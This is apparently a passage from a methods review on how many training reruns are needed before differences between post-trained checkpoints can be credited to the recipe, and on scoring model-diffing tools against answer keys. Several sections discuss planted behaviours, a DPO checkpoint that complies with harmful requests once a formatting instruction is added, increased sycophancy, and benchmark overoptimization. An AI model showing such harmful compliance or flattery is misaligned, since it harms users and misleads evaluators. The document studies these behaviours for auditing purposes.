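Chen and colleagues also tested simpler measures of internal change against rerun noise. They repeated their Qwen3 comparison with four other measures, including the difference in average feature values and the distance between raw activations, which needs no SAE. Every SFT run was outside its band on all four, and this remained true with 20 LoRA reruns. For DPO after 29 steps, between zero and three of the four runs were outside, depending on the measure. For GRPO, at most one of the five runs was outside on any measure. A tester who tried several measures on one DPO pair and reported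 the most striking result could easily present noise as a finding.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses a method called the Activation Difference Lens to infer the subject of the training from the difference in activations, rather than only measuring the size of that difference. The paper reports five repeats of each evaluation, but these rerun only the automated investigator, not the fine-tuning. The lack of fine-tuning reruns matters less for the paper's main claim, because there is no reason to expect random differences between runs to reflect the subject of the training data, and the investigator identified the general subject for 30 of 33 models. Broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace, however, so this check may not work for a pair of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 checkpoints.

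Crosscoders, the shared dictionaries that Kassem and colleagues build on, don't appear to have been tested on reruns. Chen and colleagues did not run such a test, though they note that the same band would work. To check whether their tool reports false differences, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored each feature by how much it contributes to reconstructing one copy's activations relative to the other's, with 0.5 meaning equal contributions. All the features reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the tool correctly found no differences. Two reruns would be a harder test because they do differ. A tool could pass the identical-copy test and still attribute to the recipe a feature that changed by chance in only one run.

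Studies of weight changes sometimes use random noise as the reference. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), fine-tuning updates were concentrated in far fewer directions than noise. This shows that the updates have structure, but a rerun could produce updates that are just as concentrated but in different directions.

A rerun test for crosscoders would also have to account for noise from the crosscoders themselves. Chen and colleagues used one fixed SAE for every checkpoint, but a tester usually trains a new crosscoder for each pair, and that training has its own random seed. They cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on identical data shared only about 30% of their features. Scoring a finished SAE also adds noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated its benchmarks on one SAE with five seeds, and on one benchmark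 the scores averaged 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019. By the paper's own formula, two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.07 on that benchmark for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. To find out which crosscoder features come from the recipe, a tester would need to train several crosscoders on one checkpoint pair, identify the features that appear consistently, and then look for those features in reruns of the model.

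## How many reruns a documented difference needs

The number of reruns needed depends mainly on how large the documented difference is compared with the spread between runs. For scores, a power calculation gives the number if the scores are roughly normally distributed. For distances, such as those between co-activation graphs, Chen and colleagues prove a limit that doesn't assume normality. Meeting the usual significance threshold with that limit takes many more runs.

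### The power formula

A researcher runs two recipes *n* times each and compares their average scores. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). The number of runs needed to detect a true difference of Δ is

$$n=2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of runs per recipe, and α is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. Usually α is 5%, which makes *z*_α/2 1.96. The chance of missing a real difference of size Δ is β, and the power is 1 − β. The value of *z*_β is 1.28 for 90% power and 0.84 for 80%.

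An observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time. For the observed difference to pass nine times out of ten, the true difference has to be 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, so the two *z* values are added to give 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors.

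The Greek study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used this formula with the 4.4-point standard deviation from its three seeds. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on experiments with one or a few GPUs, used a spread between seeds of about 5 points.

| Source | σ, in points | Power | Difference to detect, in points | Runs per recipe |
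|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek study | 4.4 | 90% | 6.3 | 11 |
| Greek study | 4.4 | 90% | 3.2 | 40 |
| Verma | 5 | 80% | 5 | 16 |
| Verma | 5 | 80% | 3 | 44 |
| Verma | 5 | 80% | 2 | 99 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. These numbers are per recipe, so Verma's 2-point comparison would take nearly 200 training runs. The Greek researchers could not afford even the 22 runs needed to detect their largest effect.

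Most comparisons use far fewer. With σ at 5 points and one run of each recipe, a recipe that is truly 2 points better would still score lower 39% of the time. With three runs of each, a true 5-point difference would reach significance only 23% of the time. (One caption in Verma's book calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, which contradicts both the table above the caption and the formula.)

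The formula treats σ as known. If the researcher has to estimate σ from the same runs, they need a *t*-test instead of the normal test, which requires about one more run per recipe, or 17 instead of 16.

In a published checkpoint pair, the starting checkpoint is fixed and only the trained one varies between runs. A tester can evaluate the starting checkpoint until its score is precise, and the factor of 2 then disappears. The table shows how many runs of the trained checkpoint would give 80% power to detect each of two IFEval gains between DPO and RLVR.

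| σ, in points | Gain of 1.3 (Tülu 3 8B) | Gain of 12.3 (Olmo 3 7B Think) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 | 117 | 2 |

The Olmo 3 gain needs almost no reruns under any of these guesses if the tester knows σ from another source. But Ai2 hasn't published the run-to-run spread for IFEval under either recipe.

### Which spread belongs in the formula

In the formula, σ is the standard deviation of the score across independent runs of one recipe. Verma warns against substituting the change in score between checkpoints of one run, the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions, or the spread across prompts. None of these measures how much the score would change if someone trained the model again.

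Using the wrong figure for σ can make the required number of runs look far too high or far too low. The Greek models got about 75% of the questions right, so individual answers, scored 0 or 100, have a standard deviation of about 43 points. If σ were 43, detecting the 6.3-point effect would seem to take almost a thousand runs per recipe. The Greek study also reports an error of ±3.4 points from the choice of 1,000 questions. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 1.7 points, and two runs would seem to be enough. Neither figure measures how much scores vary between reruns. Every rerun answers the same questions, so a longer test wouldn't bring the runs closer to one another.

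σ should include any evaluation noise that remains in each run's score. For example, a single GPQA evaluation of an Olmo-style model has a standard deviation of about 1.48 points. If the training spread were 1 point, evaluating every run ten times instead of once would reduce the total variance from 3.2 to 1.2 and the number of training runs needed by about 60%. Repeating evaluations usually takes less compute than other ways of reducing that number.

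Verma also describes reducing the training spread. In one comparison, a model in a 4-bit number format varied about a third as much between seeds as the same model in BF16. Since *n* depends on σ², the number of runs needed fell from 56 to about 7. This may help a developer who can choose the format, but someone checking a published recipe can't use it, because changing the format changes the recipe. Verma also had to withdraw an earlier claim, based on one seed, that the 4-bit model was as good as the BF16 one.

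The reruns should vary everything that the recipe leaves to chance. Chen and colleagues found that two DPO runs with the same seed, machine and batches matched for five steps and then diverged. Rerunning with the same seed therefore shows some of the spread, but probably not all of it. The distances between their main DPO runs, which shared one data order, had a standard deviation of 0.0012. This rose to 0.0019 when the data was shuffled separately for each run. With four runs of each kind, the increase could be due to chance, but one would expect separate shuffling to add spread.

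Verma accepts a single seed in some cases, such as a test of EAGLE-3, a method that speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose tokens for the main model to check. The number of proposed tokens accepted at a time hardly varied across prompts or temperatures, so Verma estimated the error at about ±2 percentage points without running another seed. This is reasonable for measuring one finished system, but a newly trained draft model might not do equally well, because agreement across prompts can't reveal a deviation that affects all of them. Verma rules out estimating error this way for gains from training.

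### How well a few runs measure σ

The spread between runs is itself hard to estimate. Let *s* be the standard deviation of three scores. If the scores are normal, 2*s*²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, which exceeds any value *x* with probability e^(−*x*/2). It therefore lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of cases. Solving for σ gives

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{7.38}}=0.52\,s \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{2}{0.0506}}=6.3\,s$$

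The true spread (σ) could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, which is why the Greek study's interval is so wide. The required number of runs is proportional to the square of σ, so the estimate of 11 runs per recipe could be anything from 3 to about 400.

| Runs used to estimate σ | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of *s* | Resulting range for the number of runs needed |
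|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 39 times the estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 times |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 times |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 times |

Going from three runs to five helps a great deal, mostly by ruling out very large values. After about ten, each further run adds little.

Researchers with a few seeds for each of several recipes can pool the runs to estimate σ. In the survey-opinion experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, each of eleven data mixtures had three seeds. If all the mixtures share the same σ, those 33 runs estimate it about as well as 23 runs of a single recipe would. That assumption needs checking, because a mixture that pushes every run to 0% or 100% agreement leaves little room for variation.

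The table also assumes a normal distribution, which doesn't hold if runs occasionally collapse. Estimating a collapse rate takes many runs. If one run in ten collapses, a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

### What a rerun band can certify

Another difficulty is that distances between checkpoints aren't independent observations. Four reruns have six pairwise distances, but a single unusual run affects three of them. Chen and colleagues prove a limit (their Proposition 1) that holds however the distances depend on one another.

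The null hypothesis is that the base model is just like another rerun. This means the base and the *k* reruns are exchangeable, so swapping their labels would leave every probability unchanged. One of these *k* + 1 checkpoints is the odd one out if its distance to each of the others is greater than any distance between those others. The base is the odd one out when all *k* base-to-trained distances are outside the rerun band.

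Two checkpoints can't both be the odd one out. If A and C both were, take any third checkpoint, G. A would have to be further from G than C is, and C would have to be further from G than A is. At most one of the *k* + 1 checkpoints can therefore qualify, and under the null hypothesis each is equally likely to do so. The chance that it is the base satisfies

$$p\le\frac{1}{k+1}$$

This is why four reruns can't give a *p* below 1/5. Reaching the usual 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all of them outside the band. If the tester uses only the distance from the base to one chosen run, the smallest possible *p* rises to 1/*k*.

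The size of the effect doesn't matter because the proposition assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. A gap of 17.8 standard deviations, like the one for Chen and colleagues' earlier SFT run, would be essentially impossible by chance under a normal distribution, but not under every distribution. If a process always produced four similar checkpoints and one extremely distant one, in random order, the base would be the distant one a fifth of the time, no matter how distant it was. Four reruns also can't justify the *p* = 1/7 obtained by ranking the base against their six pairwise distances as if those distances were independent.

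After submitting the paper, Chen and colleagues extended their LoRA experiment to 20 SFT reruns, with a preregistered analysis. The 190 distances between reruns formed a band from 0.0298 to 0.0390. The 20 distances from the base ranged from 0.0571 to 0.0635, all outside the band, which gives *p* ≤ 1/21, or just under 0.05. The band was two and a half times as wide as the one from the original four runs, because adding runs can only widen a range. Most of the growth was at the lower end. The upper edge, which determines whether a checkpoint is outside, rose only from 0.0381 to 0.0390.

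Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. An example is the team's earlier finding that all four SFT runs moved further from the base than any of the four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them put the four largest distances in one group. If the recipe made no difference, the chance of such a clean split would be at most

$$\frac{2\times 4!\times 4!}{8!}=\frac{1}{35}$$

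With three runs of each recipe, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10. If both recipes have the same number of runs, each needs at least four for a p-value below 0.05 to be possible. This comparison shows that SFT moved the model further than DPO did, but not that DPO moved it by more than DPO reruns differ from one another. The team also chose this calculation after seeing the results.

Testing for a change in score takes fewer reruns than testing a distance, because a score can rise or fall while a distance has no direction. If a recipe typically left a score unchanged, each rerun from a fixed starting checkpoint would be equally likely to land above or below the starting score. The probability that six reruns all moved the same way would then be 2/2⁶, or 1/32. This test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but the starting checkpoint's score has to be precise, because an error in it would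 shift all six comparisons in the same direction.

Outsiders rarely have that many runs. Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1 are not two runs of one recipe, and even if they were, a band built from that single pair could not give a *p*-value below 1/3.

### Is the base just another rerun?

One objection to the proposition is that a base model isn't exchangeable with checkpoints trained from it. Every run starts at the base, so the base has a special position even if training has no consistent effect. By the earlier geometric formula, without a consistent effect or rounding noise, the runs would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the base. The base would then almost never be the odd one out, so the true false-alarm rate would be far below 1/(*k* + 1) and the proposition would be much too conservative.

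Chen and colleagues raise the objection themselves but don't claim that their test is cautious, since graph distances may not behave like ordinary geometric ones. They seem right not to claim this, because the base can also differ from every trained checkpoint for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, the training software may save weights in a different number format, which would shift all the runs away from the base and could put them outside the band. Running the base through the whole pipeline with the learning rate set to zero would expose that kind of problem.

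The 1/21 is therefore not a literal probability that chance produced the SFT result. The gap's size, about one and a half times the largest rerun distance, and its replication on a second model are better evidence against chance.

### Late checkpoints as a substitute for reruns

Full reruns are expensive, so researchers look for cheaper ways to estimate σ. Heineman and colleagues propose using the last few checkpoints of a single run. Their framework was built for choosing benchmarks during pretraining, and it defines

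$$\text{noise}=\frac{\text{SD of the last }n\text{ checkpoint scores}}{\text{their mean}}, \qquad \text{signal}=\frac{\text{largest gap between any two models}}{\text{mean score of the models}}$$

On a benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio, scores differ much more between models with similar training budgets than between consecutive checkpoints of the same model.

Heineman and colleagues tested the signal-to-noise ratio on models trained on 25 text collections. For each benchmark, they checked how often two collections ranked in the same order with small models as with 1-billion-parameter models. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in this agreement, while signal or noise alone had little correlation with it.

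They justified using late checkpoints as the noise measure by comparing the late-checkpoint spread with the spreads from new initializations and new data orders. The correlations across benchmarks were high, and the correlation with the movement over a whole run was higher still (*R*² = 0.95). But planning reruns requires knowing the size of the spread as well as how the benchmarks rank. If the spread between runs were three times the late-checkpoint spread on every benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, yet a researcher who used the late-checkpoint figure would plan only a ninth of the runs needed.

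Applying the method to post-training assumes that the ratio of the two spreads is the same there, which may not be true. In SFT and DPO, the learning rate usually falls close to zero, so the last checkpoints may be almost identical even if another run would have given a quite different result. In RLVR, the score may still be rising at the end, which would inflate the estimate.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints works modestly better than using only the final one. In the pretraining experiments, doing this for both the small and the large models raised the agreement between their rankings from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 tasks. Heineman and colleagues point out that this reduces only one of many sources of noise.

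A more promising idea in the same paper is to change the metric. The number of runs needed depends on σ/Δ, so a measurement with less noise relative to the effect needs fewer runs. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text, instead of counting right answers. For 1-billion-parameter models, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on grade-school mathematics and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. In a base and SFT pair, however, this measure could change just because SFT taught the model to phrase answers differently. It is probably safer for comparing two chat checkpoints.

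### Reruns of a smaller model or with LoRA

Another option is to measure σ on a version of the recipe that uses less compute. This assumes that the full recipe has the same spread, or at least that someone knows how to convert one to the other.

Existing evidence provides no reliable way to estimate seed variance at one model size from another. Tülu 3's SFT scores varied about ten times as much between seeds at 70B as at 8B. If those rough estimates are right, using the 8B figure to plan 70B runs would have given about a hundredth of the number needed. Zheng and colleagues' RLVR experiments suggested the opposite trend, so correcting for size could make the estimate worse.

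Distances measured with LoRA also didn't carry over to full fine-tuning, even within one small experiment. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the distances between SFT reruns roughly tripled and the distances from the base grew about fivefold, so the ratio between them changed too.

The team uses "borrowed null" to mean judging one recipe by another's reruns. To avoid this for Tülu 3's DPO stage, it searched for a second public run but found only a reward model built on the released checkpoint. The Greek study also uses a borrowed null. It judges accuracy changes in other model families by the 7.7-point range between seeds measured on a Qwen model, but labels this as an assumption.

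Low-compute reruns are still useful for finding which measurements may be unreliable. If refusal rates vary a lot between LoRA runs of a small model, that is a reason to doubt that they are stable in the large one. A narrow spread between the small model's runs is less informative.

### Rerunning only the last stage

When early stages are expensive, researchers often repeat only the final one. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 110 billion parameters in three stages. They first trained on up to a billion tokens of documents about how an AI should behave, then did general instruction tuning, and finally used a short LoRA stage to teach the model to assign ships to trading routes. They used one seed for most results because repeating the first stage would have cost too much, and ran additional seeds of only the final stage.

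Some of their results hardly need more seeds. One model followed the rules from its training documents 90% of the time, but 13% of the time when 2% of the examples in its last training stage favoured profit instead. Even if the run-to-run standard deviation σ were 10 points, this 77-point drop would be more than five times the standard deviation of a difference between two single runs. For another model, training on the documents raised compliance with rules missing from the last stage from 26% to 37%. With the same σ, run-to-run variation could easily produce an 11-point gap.

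As in the earlier example with three SFT parents, reseeding only the last stage misses the spread that comes from the parent, σ_a, and shows only the spread that the last stage adds, σ_b. With *m* parents and *q* last-stage runs from each, the average score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{mq}$$

Repeating only the last stage from one parent checkpoint doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the parent. If the standard deviation is 1 point both between parents and between last-stage runs from the same parent, the average of twenty last-stage runs from one parent has a standard error of 1.02 points. The average of two complete pipeline runs has a slightly lower standard error, 1.00 points.

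For a fixed budget, the best number of last-stage runs per parent is

$$q=\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a parent}}{\text{cost of a last-stage run}}}$$

If the spreads are equal and training a parent costs nine times as much as a last-stage run, a researcher should train three last-stage models from each parent before moving to a new one.

A claim about the last stage alone doesn't require new parent checkpoints. To learn what Tülu 3's DPO recipe typically does to the released SFT checkpoint, one should rerun DPO from that checkpoint. Chen and colleagues estimate that two or three such runs of the 8B model would take tens of GPU-hours, which is more than their initial experiments used but very little compared with what repeating the whole release would take.

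## Whether a single checkpoint pair can serve as ground truth

A single pair can serve as ground truth, without reruns, for how its two checkpoints differ, provided that the tester has measured each difference on the checkpoints themselves. It is much weaker evidence of what the training recipe does. The published training record is unreliable as ground truth for either.

### The argument that reruns are irrelevant

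The argument for using a single pair has three premises:

1. The two checkpoints are fixed files, so everyone who downloads them compares the same weights.
2. A tester can measure any difference between them as precisely as the budget allows.
3. The tool's task is to describe how these two files differ.

If all three hold, rerunning the recipe has no bearing on whether the tool described the first two checkpoints correctly, because it only produces another checkpoint. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without a training record or any way to rerun the training. Their tools indicated that the newer version used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

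The checkpoint files are fixed, but the results a tester computes from them may still vary. Chen and colleagues found that changing the type of GPU can alter a co-activation graph about as much as rerunning the training does.

Researchers can precisely measure only the differences they think to look for. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the activations of OLMo 2 7B's SFT and DPO checkpoints. They found that the DPO checkpoint sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, while the SFT checkpoint almost never did. Standard safety tests present harmful requests without such additions, so ground truth based on those tests would have omitted this difference.

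A difference can also be real but absent from the outputs a tool is given. Kempf and colleagues' model had a hidden assumption about the user's gender but never stated it in response to their prompts. A fair answer key for a tool that reads only outputs should therefore list only differences that appear in the outputs it receives.

A difference between two checkpoints can be measured precisely and still be attributed to the wrong behaviour. In an Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee compared a midtrained Olmo 3 7B model with a cheaply fine-tuned version of it on seven behaviours, including a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. The midtrained model often failed to answer as an assistant at all. When they started its reasoning with "Okay," the gap between the models closed completely for some behaviours. Part of the apparent change in opinions or manners was therefore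 a change in how often the model gave a usable answer.

The wording of the tool's findings determines whether they only describe the two files. "The DPO checkpoint uses more bold text" does, but "DPO taught the model to use bold text" is a claim about training that the two files alone can't settle. Chen and colleagues point out that diffing studies commonly attribute any difference between the checkpoints to training, which assumes that a rerun would have produced a similar checkpoint.

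### The argument that the training record is a poor answer key

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. The answer key comes from the training record, meaning the data, the objective and the published scores.
2. The record fixes only a distribution of possible outcomes, and the released checkpoint is one draw from it.
3. The released checkpoint may therefore lack a difference that the record leads a tester to expect, or have one that the record doesn't mention.

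It follows that a tool can be right about the pair and still lose marks.

Testers can avoid the shortcut of taking the key from the record by measuring differences directly, as Xiao and Aranguri did for several differences on the OLMo 2 pair. On 500 real user prompts, the average number of bold markers per answer rose from about 1.1 to 6.1 after DPO. Replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34.

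The record does leave the outcome open, but perhaps not very far. The interpretability company Goodfire developed a method for predicting, before any training, which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which summarizes the paper *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), reports that the predictions matched what models actually learned from DPO with an *R*² of 0.9. This puts a rough limit on luck. Let *y_b* be the measured change in behaviour *b* after one run:

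$$y_b=m_b+t_b+e_b$$

Here *m* is the recipe's average effect, and *t* and *e* are the training deviation and evaluation error, as before. A prediction made before training can track *m* but not *t* or *e*. If Goodfire measured the changes in single runs, *t* and *e* together accounted for at most about 10% of the variance between behaviours. If the changes had a standard deviation of 10 points across behaviours, *t* and *e* would have a combined standard deviation of at most √0.1 × 10, or about 3.2 points. That is too small to cancel most large changes but big enough to reverse many small ones. The calculation also excludes any deviation that moved every behaviour by the same amount.

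Released checkpoints lack some expected differences and have some unexpected ones, but chance in training is only one possible reason. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci, Ai2's preference data for Olmo 3, to make models more sycophantic overall. The overall measure hardly changed, and flattery increased only in reply to nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics. The trained models also became more likely to write fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills fish, because the data included a cluster of such stories. A tester who skimmed the 260,000 preference pairs would be very unlikely to include that behavior in an answer key.

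Both surprises would probably recur in a rerun, because they arose from how hard it is to read a dataset correctly. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) suggests one reason for this difficulty, which is that post-training data shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely specifies all the conditions under which it should. Measuring the pair reveals that an expected difference is missing, but only reruns can show whether the recipe never produces that difference or just didn't in this run.

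### Scoring a perfect tool against the record

Suppose a release documents ten differences between two checkpoints. Two of them are absent from this run, and the run has one difference that nobody recorded. The checkpoints therefore differ in nine ways, and a perfect tool would report only those nine.

Recall is the share of the key that the tool finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are on the key. If the tester uses the ten documented differences as the key, the perfect tool gets

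$$\text{recall}=\frac{8}{10}=80\%, \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{8}{9}=89\%$$

Two worse tools do better.

| Tool | What it reports | Recall and precision by the documented key | True recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | the nine real differences | 80%, 89% | 100%, 100% |
| Less sensitive | the eight documented differences that are real | 80%, 100% | 89%, 100% |
| Copies the record | all ten documented differences | 100%, 100% | 89%, 80% |

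The last tool wins without examining the checkpoints. This could easily happen by accident if the tool relies on a language model that has read the release's technical report.

Two absences out of ten is realistic if the documented effects are small. If run-to-run deviations are normally distributed and an effect's average size equals their standard deviation, the effect will be absent or reversed in 16% of runs. A key with ten such effects would contain 1.6 errors on average. If each effect averaged three standard deviations, only about one key in 75 would contain an error.

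If the tester checks the ten documented items on the pair and removes the two that are absent, the perfect tool's recall rises to 100%. Its precision stays at 89% until the tester also checks the unlisted finding. A fair score therefore requires checking both the key and everything the tool reports. These checks still can't reveal a difference that neither the tester nor the tool has noticed. Pooling the confirmed findings of several tools would help, since each tool's recall could then fall for missing what another found.

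The items on a key may also overlap. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* measured the values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expressed at each stage of post-training and found that safety-related values weakened during DPO. The dataset alone predicted the changes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Most of the change came from the model refusing less often. If a key listed each weakened value separately, a tool would lose points for reporting, correctly and more simply, that the later model refuses less.

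### How diffing studies choose their reference answers

Researchers usually use planted behaviours as ground truth. To decide whether a tool has found one, Kassem and colleagues steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations and watching what changes. When they turned up the feature for false baking facts, even the base model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Steering shows that the feature affects behaviour in the models tested, but not that another fine-tuning run would have produced the same feature.

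Kassem and colleagues also count a false positive whenever a method finds no working feature for a model, which most people would call a miss. By this definition, their tool has a false positive rate of 0% and one competitor has a rate of 40%, but these figures describe recall. They tested the three top-ranked features for each model, and in most cases only the first had a systematic effect. If the tool reported all three, its precision would be closer to a third.

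Without planted behaviours, researchers check findings on the pair itself. Kempf and colleagues do this with a language model that judges 500 new pairs of answers. For each finding, they calculate how often the behaviour appears and, when it does, how often the finding is right about which model shows it. The finding that one model gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. This method measures whether reported differences are real but, as they acknowledge, it can't measure how many differences the tool missed.

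Findings about a model's internals can also be checked without an answer key or a rerun. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined 3,176 features that an older type of crosscoder had labelled as existing only in a chat model. It tested how much of each feature was also present in the base model and found that most were not specific to the chat model.

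Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers, and they say no ground truth exists for such comparisons. They therefore also tested their tool on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two artificial models. The tool found more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that trade-off because missing a dangerous difference is worse for an auditor than checking a false alarm. The synthetic test can measure recall exactly, but real models may not be built from such tidy concepts.

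Few of these studies repeat the training that produced the models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues did so for one planted behaviour in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They used seven training methods to build 61 models covering three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. For the quirk of believing false facts about cakes, they trained each version with three data orders. The tools' scores barely changed between orders in almost every case, and the few larger changes were still much smaller than the differences between training methods.

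This is the best evidence that training noise matters little when testing diffing tools, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that the tools generally did poorly on the cake models, and scores near the bottom of a scale have little room to vary. The more important result may be that the method used to plant a quirk strongly affects how easy it is to find. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk about 41% of the time on average, but only about 11% of the time when the quirk was planted through edits to OLMo 2's own DPO data. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing tools on models built with several methods and not treating any single model's result as meaningful.

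Their edited DPO stage also suggests a better test pair, made by running the stage twice, once with the planted data and once without. One difference between the checkpoints would then have a known cause, and the rest would be mostly rerun noise. A good tool should find the planted difference without attributing the others to the data.

| Study | Source of the reference answer | What the researchers repeated |
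|---|---|---|
| Kempf and colleagues | planted behaviours, and checks on the pair | no training runs |
| Kassem and colleagues | ten planted models, checked by steering | no fine-tuning runs |
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | known fine-tuning data | the automated investigator |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | synthetic concepts, and steering of real models | the synthetic experiment, with five seeds |
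| Szablewski and colleagues | three planted quirks | training for one quirk, with three data orders |
| Xiao and Aranguri | answers sampled from the released pair | DPO with altered data |
| Chen and colleagues | distances between reruns | training, with up to 20 SFT seeds |

### From a measured difference to its cause

Once a tester has measured every item on the answer key, the key is correct for that pair of checkpoints, but it can't show why they differ. To find out why, someone has to change the suspected cause and train again.

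Xiao and Aranguri found a weakness in the DPO model of OLMo 2 7B. On 120 prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, the model gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time. They ranked the preference pairs by how closely each matched the change in behaviour, removed the top 30,000 and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. The rate fell to 2.9%.

Their error bars reflect the choice of prompts but not training variance. As a control, however, they also retrained three times after removing pairs at random. Random removal should hardly change what the model learns, so these runs are close to reruns. The three runs had rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%. Together with the original 7.6%, these rates have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so two single runs would typically differ by about 1 point. The targeted removal lowered the rate by 4.8 points, which is very unlikely to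 be due to chance. The ranking of methods is less certain. When they removed 12,000 pairs, the new method reached 3.3% and an older one 3.1%, and another pair of runs could easily reverse that order.

A cheaper control is to compare the altered run with the released checkpoint. Ai2 (2026) quotes a Goodfire researcher who says that the team changed one component of the pipeline and measured the effect against the official Olmo checkpoints. The result of such a comparison is

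measured effect = effect of the change + *t*_altered − *t*_official

The score difference between a single pair of checkpoints includes random variation from both runs, and developers may have chosen the official checkpoint for its high scores. Repeating the unaltered recipe on the same machines, preferably several times, gives a fairer baseline.

Rosser and Lee's experiments show why a plausible match between data and behaviour isn't enough to establish that the data caused the behaviour. They removed the 10% of SFT examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour and retrained. For every behaviour except refusal, this was generally no better than removing examples at random. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data didn't make bold text less common in answers, and training only on coding problems still produced a liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect that the midtrained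 model already had most of these habits and that almost any assistant data brings them out. They used LoRA on 1% of the Olmo 3 SFT data, so the full recipe may work differently.

These results are consistent with Xiao and Aranguri's success, because the behaviour they traced was a failure to refuse. Goodfire traced two other changes, invented web links and the flattery about physics, to preference data but could only partly undo them.

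Only one of Rosser and Lee's retrained models mentioned ethical frameworks much less often, but it also scored like the midtrained model on every other behaviour, so the fine-tuning had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant. A tester who measured no other behaviour would have attributed the drop to the data removal.

Very large effects can support a claim about the recipe without reruns. Apart from collapses, the largest standard deviations between reruns in the SFT, DPO and RLVR studies were under 8 points, so a change of 30 points would be about four times as large. A collapse can cause an even larger change, as in the Greek study, so a tester should check that the later model works normally on other tasks before attributing a large drop to the recipe.

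Applying the same recipe to other base models partially replicates a result. Goodfire trained Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on Ai2's preference data and found that they became more willing to answer harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri saw the formatting weakness again in OLMo 2 32B, at a rate of 25%. Each model comes from a separate run with its own random variation, so agreement between them makes it likely that the data pushes models in this direction. But the gap between 7.6% and 25% could come from the base model, the settings or the run. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that when research groups agree on the direction of an effect, their agreement doesn't show how widely the effect varies between reruns.

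### Four cases

Olmo 3 7B Think's gain of about 12 points on IFEval after RLVR is sound ground truth for that pair of checkpoints. It supports the claim that the recipe raises the score, but it doesn't show how large the gain usually is. The key should record the result as "scores higher on IFEval" rather than "follows instructions better", because training can fit the types of constraint that IFEval tests. The Tülu 3 report by Lambert and colleagues has an appendix on overoptimizing for IFEval during RLVR.

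The GPQA shifts of two or three points between stages of the same model may be evaluation noise. They therefore don't yet belong in an answer key, and a tester can't mark a tool wrong for reporting no change in scientific ability. Even if repeated evaluation confirmed them, shifts this small would be weak evidence that DPO or RLVR caused them.

In the Greek study, the switch to reasoning in Greek is clear from any single pair of checkpoints. The cause is almost certainly the Greek reasoning in the training examples, since it is hard to think of anything else in the recipe that would have this effect. But a tester shouldn't reuse an answer key made for one of the study's seeds on another, because the share of answers without the requested final line varied widely between seeds.

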